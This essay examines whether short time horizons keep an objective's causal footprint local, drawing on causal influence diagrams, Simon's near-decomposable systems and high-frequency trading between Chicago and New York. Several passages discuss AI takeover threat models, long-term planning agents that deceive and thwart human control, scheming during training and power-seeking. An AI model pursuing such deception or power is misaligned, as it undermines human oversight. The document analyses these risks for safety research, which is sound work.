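# Short-Horizon Objectives with Worldwide Causal Footprints

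## What are an objective's time horizon and causal footprint?

An objective's time horizon is the period after an action within which results still count towards the objective. Its causal footprint is everything that affects whether the objective succeeds, along with everything that changes when someone pursues it. An objective with a short time horizon can still have a large causal footprint. In high-frequency trading, for example, firms use automated systems to hold positions briefly and profit from reacting faster than others. A firm can buy shares and sell them again within milliseconds, and whether it makes money can depend on a price in a city a thousand kilometres away.

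The mismatch matters for AI because some ideas for making advanced systems safer depend on how far ahead their goals extend. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems with only short-term goals, such as producing a piece of software or a bridge design that people can judge on its own merits once it exists. They write that such systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", including taking over the world, though they accept that short-term systems may carry many other risks. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would draw a similar line in law by prohibiting the building of sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", because such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control.

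Neither argument strictly needs a system with only short-term goals to stay within a narrow domain as well. That is a stronger hope, easily added to both arguments, and the millisecond trade casts doubt on it.

### Three clocks

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse. The horizon belongs to the objective, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, it has an exact form. At step i the program should choose the action that maximises the expected value of

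r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, treat myopic (short-sighted) optimisation as the case γ = 0, in which only the immediate reward counts. For values in between, the horizon fades instead of stopping. At γ = 0.9 a reward 44 steps away still counts for about one per cent of its face value. A step also has no fixed length in seconds. It ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds, so one step might be a chess move or a long computer program.

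An action's effects can outlast the objective's time horizon by any amount. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, describes a model that learns to be harmless from feedback on its conversations with users. Its developers want it to refuse a request for help with a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for a decade. The feedback covers a short exchange, but the harm from helping would come ten years later.

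The system that pursues an objective often takes far longer to build than the objective lasts. Farquhar and colleagues propose a method in which part of the reward for a single action is an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. They suggest producing the estimate with prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. A program could therefore train for months on a reward that covers one step. Similarly, a trading firm may spend years on equipment for trades that last milliseconds.

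The term "time horizon" has a different meaning in AI evaluation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that it is the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time, where difficulty is measured by how long a skilled person would need. On one set of software tasks, this figure rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026, doubling about every seven months at first and faster recently. It measures a system's ability, which is separate from how long the system's objective lasts. For example, a system that can do sixteen-hour tasks may have an objective that ends within a second, and a thermostat can have an objective that lasts all winter despite having almost no ability.

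### Dependence, effects and control

Distance needs as much care as time, because a remote event can determine whether an objective succeeds even if the person pursuing it cannot affect that event. The pursuit can also wreck something that has no bearing on success. Causal influence diagrams distinguish these cases. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the diagrams with a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Each node stands for something that can vary, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The recommendation is the decision node, D, and fitness is the outcome node, U (for utility), which the program should maximize. The program cannot observe how active the user is, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker, so one arrow runs from activity to the step count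 and another from the step count to D. An arrow into D means that the information is available at the time of the decision. Arrows never form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

A street baker wants to sell today's bread. D is the number of loaves to bake before dawn, and U is the money in the till at closing time. A chain of arrows runs from D to the loaves on the shelf, then to the loaves sold, then to U. Last summer's wheat harvest affects this chain through the amount of flour in the storeroom, and the weather affects it through the number of people who walk past. Two more arrows lead away from the chain, one to the grocer across the road, who loses a little trade with every loaf sold, and one to a pig farmer, who gets the unsold loaves.

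An objective's dependence covers every node with a directed path to U, which is a chain of arrows all pointing forwards. For the baker these nodes are the harvest, the flour, the weather, the passers-by, the loaves on the shelf and the loaves sold. The wheat may have grown on another continent, so even this objective's dependence may extend across an ocean. A path through D counts only if the information could improve the decision. If the fitness tracker works out a walking distance from the step count, the path from that distance through D doesn't count, because the distance adds no information to the step count. An objective's effects are all the nodes that a directed path from D reaches. For the baker these are the shelf, the sales, the till, the grocer's trade and the pig farmer's feed.

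Dependence and effect can each occur without the other. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates dependence without effect with a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when it has no way to cause one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of effect without dependence, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he could have the money anyway, but a guarantee that the car would burn anyway would change nothing for him, so the car's destruction is not one of his reasons.

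A control incentive is a reason to influence something because the influence would improve the objective's result. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the idea exact with a thought experiment. Suppose that the decision-maker follows a best possible policy. Now give one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let only the consequences of X change with it. If the expected outcome changes too, so that

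E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

and if this holds for every best policy, then there is an "instrumental control incentive" on X. It is instrumental because X is a means to U.

They then prove a criterion that depends only on the diagram's arrows. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to U. In other words, X must be in both the dependence and the effects. Besides the till itself, this leaves the baker with the loaves on the shelf and the loaves sold. The harvest is excluded because the baker cannot change it, and the grocer's trade is excluded because it does not influence the till.

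Saying that a diagram admits an incentive is weaker than saying that the incentive exists. Without the path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but with it some numbers produce an incentive and others may not. Everitt and colleagues prove that some numbers do by constructing a case in which every node on the path copies the one before it. U then equals D, so the best choice is 1, and resetting X to its value under the choice 0 lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0. Real quantities need not behave like that. If the baker is choosing between 60 and 80 loaves and only 40 customers will come, each for one loaf, the takings are the same either way. The baker then has no reason to want a fuller shelf, even though the path through the shelf is still there. With 100 customers the baker does have a reason, although the diagram is the same.

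The criterion is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what. Everitt and colleagues concede that such diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that themselves change, which seems a real limitation for anyone studying markets. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. For example, the baker has no incentive to hurt the grocer, but selling more bread does hurt the grocer, and a baker who wanted to hurt the grocer might make exactly the same decisions.

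Usage also varies between authors. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence, which includes accidental side effects. This is a cautious choice when looking for possible harm, but it blurs the difference between Bob's insurance money and Alice's car, a difference that matters a lot for short-horizon objectives.

### The same diagram for a trader

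For example, a trader in New York might buy shares there on news of a price rise in Chicago and sell them five milliseconds later. D is the choice whether to buy, and U is the profit on the resale. The Chicago price affects U both by informing D, through a message to the trader's computer, and by prompting rival firms to buy, which raises the New York price at which the trader hopes to sell. The trader's own order affects the price paid and slightly raises the New York price. Other firms in Chicago then react to news of that price, which also enters the valuation of every fund that holds the shares.

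The table leaves out D and U themselves.

| | Baker (horizon of one working day) | Trader (horizon of five milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | harvest, flour, weather, passers-by, loaves on the shelf, loaves sold | first Chicago price, message carrying it, rivals' orders, price paid, resale price in New York |
| Effects | loaves on the shelf, loaves sold, grocer's trade, pig feed | price paid, resale price in New York, later Chicago price, fund valuations |
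| Possible control incentives | loaves on the shelf, loaves sold | price paid, resale price in New York |

A ten-hour working day is about seven million times as long as the trader's five-millisecond horizon, yet only the trader's actions reach another city. Two invented cases cannot show how often this happens, but if the trader's diagram is even roughly right, a shorter horizon does not always mean a smaller footprint.

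The horizon affects the trader's diagram. Light needs about 3.3 milliseconds to cover a thousand kilometres, so a reaction from Chicago can't reach New York until at least 6.7 milliseconds after the order, and by then the trader has sold. The order therefore affects the later Chicago price, but that price has no path to U. If the trader held the shares for a full second, the path would exist, and the trader might have a reason to move the Chicago price.

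Farquhar and colleagues prove something similar for learning systems. At any given step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a control incentive over the state of its environment and its rewards at that step and every later one. Their myopic version limits this incentive to the current step's state and rewards. A short horizon therefore excludes causal paths that run through later times, but it does not limit how far away the effects can be. The state at a single step can include every part of the world that responds before the step ends.

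How much of the world responds that quickly depends on coupling, which is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system passes to other parts. Today's sales on the baker's street have almost no influence on the world wheat price by closing time, whereas share prices in two cities joined by a fast link can move together within milliseconds. Scale is the size of an action relative to the system, counting all copies and repetitions of it. One order for a hundred shares in a large company would barely move the price in New York, let alone in Chicago, so this trader has almost no reason to control either price. A thousand computers running the same program on the same message would order a hundred thousand shares at almost the same moment, but each computer's diagram would have the same arrows as before.

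## Why would a short horizon be expected to keep an objective local?

The trader's reach is surprising because most quick jobs are local. Someone who wants a cup of tea in five minutes has no reason to interfere with the plantation it came from. The confinement view is the expectation that a short horizon keeps an objective's causal footprint small. Three arguments support it better than everyday examples do, and each can hold where the others fail. Effects take time to spread, gaining power usually helps only later, and large systems tend to consist of parts that barely affect one another in the short run.

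### Effects take time to spread

Effects take time to travel. A rumour spreads one conversation at a time, a grain ship needs weeks to cross an ocean, and no signal travels faster than light. Delay can therefore remove a control incentive, because an effect that arrives after the horizon ends doesn't count towards the objective. The trader, for example, sold before any reaction from Chicago could arrive. Similarly, a huge flour order from the baker might raise prices at a foreign mill next month, but it would not increase tonight's takings.

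This argument is close to a proof, but it covers only control incentives, not dependence or effects. Even for control, it sets only an outer limit, which is loose wherever responses are fast. One day is too short for the baker to profit from moving the world wheat price through next year's planting, but it is long enough for traders on every large exchange to react to an order and then to each other's reactions.

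### Power pays off late

Suppose someone's only goal is to bite an apple already in their hand. Money, allies or an army wouldn't help. Now suppose the bite has to happen a trillion years from now. The apple and the eater would both have to last through decay, theft and the death of the sun, and almost any resource would improve the odds. The goal is still a single bite, but the eater now has a reason to gather power.

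Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis (2012) holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this conflates several claims. Power might help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents might pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic version of the thesis. A short horizon would instead make the power useless to the agent, so safety would not depend on the agent's scruples.

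A small calculation shows when this works. An agent can earn 1 unit per step from the start, or it can spend ten steps gathering resources, earn nothing meanwhile, and then earn 3 units per step. Over H steps the two plans yield

H and 3(H − 10),

so gathering pays only if H is more than 15. With an endless future and a discount factor γ, it pays only if 3γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires a γ above about 0.896. Below these thresholds the agent has no reason to gather anything. But the thresholds depend on how long the gathering takes. If the agent could get the same resources in one step, a horizon of two steps would be enough to make it worthwhile. The argument also leaves untouched any power that the agent already has and can use at once.

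A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 seems to contradict all this. It shows that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, and, as Thorstad notes, it covers every discount factor from 0 up to 1. In their example, an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into permanent shutdown. "Tend" means that if you shuffle a set of rewards among the states in every possible way, entering a room is best in at least as many shuffles as shutting down.

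"At least as many" allows a tie, and a very short-sighted agent produces one. If γ is close to zero and all the rewards differ, only the reward in the next state matters. Each of the three moves leads to one next state, so each is best in a third of the shuffles. A far-sighted agent would instead look for the best state to stay in permanently. The rooms contain three states where it could stay, and shutdown must beat all three, which happens in at most a quarter of the shuffles. With a hundred such states in each room, the far-sighted agent would choose shutdown in fewer than one in two hundred shuffles, while the short-sighted agent would still choose it in a third. So the theorem is compatible with the confinement view. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they limit this conjecture to γ close to 1.

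### Rooms with good walls

Neither delay nor the late payoff of power limits what an objective depends on. A third argument supports such a limit, provided the system is nearly decomposable. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses this term for systems made of subsystems whose links to each other are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, as a room's temperature might depend on the average temperature next door but not on which corner is warmest.

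Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The building is nearly decomposable if the cubicles can be grouped so that r_ij is large only when i and j are in the same group, and is at most some small number ε when they are in different groups.

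With invented numbers, take room A with cubicles A1 and A2, and room B with cubicles B1 and B2. The coefficients, per hour, are:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Here ε is 0.01. The cubicles start at 28, 20, 18 and 10 degrees, in that order. The temperature of A1 changes at the rate

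1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1),

and the others follow the same pattern. After t hours, the gap between the two cubicles in either room is 8e^(−2t) degrees, and the gap between the two rooms' averages is 10e^(−0.02t) degrees. Three hours in, the cubicles in each room are within 0.02 degrees of each other, but the rooms are still 9.4 degrees apart. It takes five days for that gap to shrink to 0.9 degrees.

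Now suppose someone's objective is to make A1 as warm as possible three hours from now. One extra degree in A2 at the start adds 0.48 degrees to A1 at the deadline. One extra degree in B1 adds about 0.015, roughly a thirtieth as much. Because the horizon is short, the objective depends almost entirely on room A, and almost any useful action has to be taken there. With a deadline five days away, the same two changes would add 0.27 and 0.23 degrees, so warming room B would matter nearly as much as warming the cubicle next to A1.

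If another thin partition replaces the wall, the coefficients of 0.01 become 1, and a three-hour horizon no longer keeps the objective local. A degree in A2 and a degree in B1 now each add 0.25. "Short run" therefore means short compared with the time heat takes to even out between the rooms, which is on the order of 50 hours with the good wall and half an hour without it.

Simon uses a parable about two watchmakers to explain why we might expect the world to divide into parts that affect each other only weakly. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall to pieces whenever he puts them down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that form piece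 by piece will therefore mostly be ones with stable pieces. Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but finds them common in nature. He also raises the possibility that people notice hierarchies because other kinds of complexity are too hard to understand.

The parable gives weaker support for locality in markets and communication networks, which people often build to remove barriers. Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable, because the price of one commodity depends significantly on only a few other prices, plus aggregates such as the general price level. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. He also defined social subsystems by who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom, and pointed out that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. By that definition,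 trading desks in New York and Chicago could belong to the same subsystem. Even where near-decomposability holds, then, it confines a short-horizon objective only to a subsystem, which may be thousands of kilometres wide.

### Barak and Edelman's case for short-term AI

*High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists "myopic" AI, which has a short horizon, among several ways to get useful work safely from deliberately limited systems. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman go further and argue that such systems would give up little. They argue that a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals overpower humanity, requires two conditions. A powerful AI with long-term goals must exist, and the only powerful AIs in several key domains must be ones with long-term goals. They doubt the second condition because a long-term AI would face people equipped with short-term AIs.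 They therefore compare a firm run entirely by AI with a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that skill in processing information has diminishing returns at long horizons. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks at longer range until no model does much better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same of strategy in business and politics, where long horizons and large numbers of interacting agents make outcomes hard to predict, so an AI engineer would be much more valuable than an AI chief executive.

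Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. If processing information were what mattered most in leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence, because boards also select for charisma, experience and connections, and selecting for several traits at once lowers the average on each, even if every one of them helps. Edelman, commenting on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point, but added that advanced short-term AI might supply whatever a cleverer chief executive would.

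Another argument is that systems with short-term objectives are easier to train. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with H. With a one per cent risk per step, an attempt has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten steps, but only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting through a thousand. Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will therefore build powerful systems with short-term training objectives.

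Barak and Edelman's claim that short-term systems "cannot by design" aim at taking over the world is partly a matter of definition. If takeover is a long-term goal, a system with only short-term goals doesn't have it. It is an open question whether developers can build such a system. Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, a danger that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano emphasized in reply. They expect avoiding this danger to be easier than giving good values to an AI meant to care about the long term.

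### Next week's stocks

Barak and Edelman call a goal "long-term" if, like taking over the world, it requires planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents. Most of their examples can't show which of these conditions matters, because all three rise together, but one example can.

| Goal | Time | People whose behaviour affects the result | Barak and Edelman's label |
|---|---|---|---|
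| Win a chess game | hours | one opponent | short-term |
| Choose stocks today for the best return next week | a week | everyone who trades those stocks | short-term |
| Maximise a company's market value over a decade | ten years | staff, customers, rivals, investors | long-term |
| Maximise a country's GDP for the next generation | decades | its population and trading partners | long-term |

The return on the stocks depends on a vast number of people in a complex system, yet the goal counts as short-term, so the label seems to be based only on time.

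Barak and Edelman could reasonably reply that their definition concerns the agents a plan has to deal with, which may be far fewer than the agents on whom the result depends. A small investor takes prices as given and needn't persuade, outwit or even identify anyone else in the market. The objective depends on many agents, but that dependence gives the investor almost no useful control. On this reading, the label "local" is right, though the investor's small size is part of the reason, along with the one-week limit.

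Suppose a fund large enough to move prices has the same goal. It might buy heavily on Monday and spread a rumour on Thursday. Its plan involves many agents but still fits within the week, so the deadline alone does not keep the goal local, whichever label Barak and Edelman give it. If they called the goal long-term, a one-week deadline would not be enough to make a goal short-term, and the label would depend on the size of whoever pursued it. If they still called it short-term, a short-term goal could give its holder a reason to manipulate an entire market.

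They could still answer that they made a narrower claim, about takeover. A takeover, as they picture it, might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret, which nobody can do in a week. That defence seems right for as long as those steps take years, but it does not support the broader hope that short-term goals stay local.

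More recent writing partly supports both sides. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog that published the 2022 essay, reports exponential gains in capability but improvements in alignment too small for the rising stakes. Faster progress doesn't by itself refute the essay, since a day-long programming task still ends in a product that people can judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written about two years after the early-2024 talk it looks back on, takes a more worried position but supports the idea that time horizons matter. Of the three sources of catastrophe considered in the talk, its author gave the highest probability, 20 to 25 per cent, to training by results on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons.

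Barak has since named two developments that would change his assessment. One is evidence that models have persistent long-term goals of their own, which stay the same whether a model is acting or monitoring another model. The other is a switch from many agents with restricted contexts to a single system that talks to everyone and keeps the full context. This switch would remove the separation between conversations, even if no goal became longer-term. In Simon's building, removing the walls between rooms was enough to make a three-hour objective depend on the room next door.

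## How does a trade lasting milliseconds depend on distant systems?

Trading firms have spent hundreds of millions of dollars reducing the communication delay between the futures market outside Chicago and the stock exchanges outside New York. Their automated systems buy in one place on news from the other and sell moments later. These trades are over almost at once, but they depend on distant prices, radio towers, clocks and cooling machines.

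### Order books and stale quotes

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists current offers to buy or sell, with their prices and amounts. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. When someone sends an order to buy at the best ask or higher, the exchange's matching engine pairs it with the waiting offer to make a trade. The engine fills orders with better prices first and, among orders at the same price, older ones first. It also processes the messages about each security one at a time, and would do so even if a million arrived at the same moment, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*.

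Market makers keep both a bid and an ask in the order book and earn the spread when others trade with them. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency firms had taken over this business on most exchanges. The danger for a market maker is that news changes a security's value while an old price, called a stale quote, is still in the book. Latency arbitrage means trading against a stale quote before the market maker can cancel it.

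In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) trace the profit from trading against stale quotes to the exchange's rule of processing messages one at a time, so earning it doesn't require secret information or even a head start. If ten equally fast firms see the same public news at the same instant, the one that owns the stale quote tries to cancel it while the other nine try to trade against it. The engine has to process one message first, so the owner loses nine times out of ten. A slightly faster firm would win almost every time. In *When Finance Meets Physics*, Angel (2014) notes that the firm that comes second loses whether it is a minute or a nanosecond behind.

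### One trade from Aurora to Carteret

The E-mini S&P 500 future is a contract worth 50 dollars times the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades on CME, a derivatives exchange with its matching engine in Aurora, Illinois. SPY is a fund that tracks the same index, and one of the places where its shares trade is Nasdaq's matching engine in Carteret, New Jersey, 1,179 km away. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, give average prices for 2010 to 2012 of $65,000 for the future, which moved in steps of $12.50, and $130 for a SPY share, which moved in steps of one cent. One step up in the future therefore implies a rise in SPY of

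(12.50 / 65,000) × 130 = 0.025 dollars,

or two and a half cents. With invented quotes for SPY, a trade might run like this:

1. A buyer in Aurora pays $12.50 more for the future than the last buyer did. In Carteret, SPY has a best bid of $130.00 and a best ask of $130.01.
2. A firm's computer in Aurora picks up the new price and sends it east by microwave radio.
3. About four milliseconds later, the firm's computer in Carteret receives the message and works out that SPY is now worth two and a half cents more. The ask of $130.01 is stale.
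4. Within a few microseconds (millionths of a second), several firms send orders to buy at $130.01, and the market maker sends a cancellation.
5. The matching engine reaches one of the buy orders first and fills it with 1,000 shares. The other buy orders fail, and so does the cancellation.
6. The quotes settle at $130.02 and $130.03. The winner sells at $130.02 and makes ten dollars before fees.

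This would count as an opportunity under the test in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), which requires the midpoint between bid and ask to jump more than a cent above the previous best ask. Here the midpoint moves to $130.025, above the threshold of $130.02.

Budish and colleagues found that the future, which trades in Illinois, moved first in 88.56 per cent of the arbitrage opportunities between it and SPY, and they attributed this to where the market forms its prices. Kuhle's *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) offers a different explanation. An investor who splits a large order between the two markets can't make both halves arrive together, because ordinary connections have random delays. Exposing the order early costs less in the future's market, which is larger, so the investor has a reason to let that half arrive first. In Kuhle's model of an investor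 in Albany, about 98 per cent of such orders reach Chicago first. If Kuhle is right, the firm in Carteret depends on a decision made in Albany that it sees only through trading in Illinois. Under either explanation, its trade depends on an earlier event hundreds of kilometres away.

### Watching the news arrive

Laughlin and colleagues could time this process from outside because both exchanges publish precisely timed records. For each of 558 trading days between April 2010 and August 2012, they found every millisecond in which the last traded price of the future had changed, then added up the changes in SPY orders on Nasdaq during the 30 milliseconds before and after. The price rose about 10,000 times a day. On a typical day in February 2012, in the seventh millisecond after a rise, high-frequency traders removed an average of about 400 SPY shares from the ask side and added about 400 to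 the bid side.

The delay shrank by almost half as firms built new links:

| Link between the Chicago area and New Jersey | One-way time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Best fibre-optic route, April 2010 | 7.25–7.95 |
| Spread Networks' shorter fibre route, from August 2010 | about 6.65 |
| Microwave networks licensed by 2012 (estimates) | 4.2–5.2 |
| Quincy's microwave service, after July 2015 | 3.982 |
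| Light in a vacuum | 3.93 |

Microwave links are faster than fiber-optic cables because signals travel faster through air than through glass, and because a chain of towers can follow a straighter line than a cable. WatersTechnology's *Quincy* reports a time for Quincy, a company that sells market data by microwave, that could be cut by only about 0.05 milliseconds.

SPY trading sped up about thirtyfold whenever the futures price moved. In their introduction, Laughlin and colleagues attribute 20 per cent of all SPY trading over two years to these moves, but their more detailed calculation gives an average of 15 per cent, or 20 billion shares. Both figures are based on timing, so in principle some third event could have moved both markets. Laughlin and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. The falling delays support them, because SPY trading in New Jersey would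 not respond faster to a common cause just because someone had opened a better link from Illinois.

The new links cost more than $500 million. Spread Networks' cable cost about $300 million, and building the microwave networks and running them for five years cost about $250 million. Laughlin and colleagues calculate that the news they carry for these SPY trades amounts to only about one bit per second, close to the speed of Thomas Edison's stock ticker.

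### How far a horizon can reach

A signal travelling at speed v during a horizon h covers at most the distance

d = v × h.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Half the Earth's circumference is about 20,000 km, so a signal in a perfectly direct fibre could reach the far side of the world in about 100 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum would cover the same distance in 67 milliseconds.

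| Horizon | Farthest point by fibre | Farthest point by light in a vacuum | Farthest point from which light could also return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 2 km | 3 km | 1.5 km |
| 1 millisecond | 200 km | 300 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | 750 km |
| 100 milliseconds | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth | 15,000 km |
| 1 second | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth |

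The last column matters for control because a distant system's reaction has to return before the sale. Five milliseconds is too short for a reaction to return from Aurora, just as the hypothetical trader had too little time for one to return from Chicago. In a full second, a signal can travel to anywhere on Earth and back, so only slow responses or weak coupling can keep a control incentive local.

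The formula does not limit a trade's dependence on earlier events. A trade lasting ten microseconds can depend on a price set in Tokyo a tenth of a second earlier, or on last year's harvest, as long as the news arrived before the trade began.

From late 2011, Laughlin and colleagues saw SPY respond to futures moves in less than 3.93 milliseconds, before any signal from the futures exchange could have arrived. Programs in New Jersey may have learned to predict the moves, or firms with computers at both exchanges may have used synchronised clocks to time their orders, so that one earlier decision moved both markets together. Neither explanation requires a signal faster than light. In the second case, though, the horizon must be measured from the decision rather than from when the orders reach the exchanges, because a program that buys and sells within a millisecond could be carrying out part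 of a plan sent across the country beforehand.

### Trading from the middle of the ocean

The same limit raises the question of where a trader should stand. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, consider two exchanges, X and Y, that trade closely related securities, such as shares of one company listed in two countries. The prices drift apart and then come back together. A trader somewhere between the exchanges receives both prices late, and sends a buy order to one and a sell order to the other. Moving closer to X makes the news from X fresher and the orders to X quicker, but does the opposite for Y. Under simplifying assumptions, the best distance from X is

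D × a_Y / (a_X + a_Y),

where D is the distance between the exchanges and each a measures how fast the price at that exchange returns to normal. If both return equally fast, the best place is halfway. If the price at X returns three times as fast, it is a quarter of the way from X to Y.

Wissner-Gross and Freer used share turnover to estimate these speeds and worked out the best location for each of the 1,326 pairs of 52 major exchanges. Many of these locations are in the ocean or in other places with few cables.

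Two computers, one at each exchange, could carry out the same plan. However, neither exchange could check in real time that an offsetting order had gone to the other, so each might require collateral against the trader's full position there. A trader located between the exchanges could have a trusted local agency certify both orders as they left. The best place for a trade that lasts milliseconds therefore depends on the speed of light, trading habits in two countries and both exchanges' collateral rules. This result comes from a model and doesn't show that anyone trades from an intermediate site. The New Jersey firms that Laughlin and colleagues describe keep their computers inside the exchanges' data centres.

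### Clocks, cooling and clearing

These trades depend on shared clocks and communication links as well as prices. CME timed its records with signals from GPS satellites, which provide a common clock accurate to about 50 billionths of a second. Firms that coordinate orders across cities also need a common clock. Rain, power failures and damaged towers can interrupt a microwave link, and operators of the fastest networks accept some loss of reliability in return for speed.

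CME handled more than 26 million contracts on an average day in October 2025. All of that trading, including positions that firms held for only a few milliseconds, depended on the chillers in a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, where CME rents space for its matching engines. On the evening of Thanksgiving in November 2025, the cooling failed and the temperature inside rose above 38 °C, despite freezing weather outdoors. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that CME expected a short interruption and decided against switching to its backup site near New York. The outage lasted about ten hours. It stopped trading in oil, gold and interest-rate contracts from Tokyo to London, and also affected palm oil on the Malaysian exchange. After CME restored trading, some market makers held back until they were sure the problem was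 fixed.

The profit depends on institutions that work much more slowly. A trader who buys and resells SPY within milliseconds knows the profit at once, but in the United States the shares and cash change hands on the next business day. Until then, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the trade if either defaults. Without that guarantee, the trader could lose money if a counterparty became insolvent before settlement.

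American law also makes a trade depend on distant exchanges, because the order protection rule requires a stock exchange to avoid trading at a price worse than one displayed at another exchange. Angel gives an example in which one exchange cuts its ask from $10 to $9 while a second exchange, which the news has not yet reached, fills an order at $10. The second exchange traded at the best price it knew of, but to an observer at the first it appears to have broken the rule. In *Engineered Simultaneity*, Borrill (2026) argues that no engineering can remove this disagreement, since the best available price depends on where someone computes it. The delays are short, as light takes at most 186 microseconds to travel between the three main clusters of stock exchanges in New Jersey. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed to abolish the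 rule. That would remove one legal reason for an exchange to take account of distant prices, but the commercial reasons would remain.

### The size of the race

Budish and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage between the future and SPY was worth about $75 million a year. That is one pair of securities among thousands, and public order books don't show how much arbitrage between the others is worth, because they don't record orders that arrive too late.

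Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages, including every failed attempt to trade or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against or cancel the same quote at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. For a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds, less time than light needs to cross a small town. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

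Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. Each was worth about £2 on average, and about a fifth showed a loss one second later. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the defeats. Other investors pay for the races because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to faster firms. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races, for example by collecting orders into frequent auctions, would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

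They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This global figure is much less certain than the British evidence because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules. On the other hand, it leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races take place.

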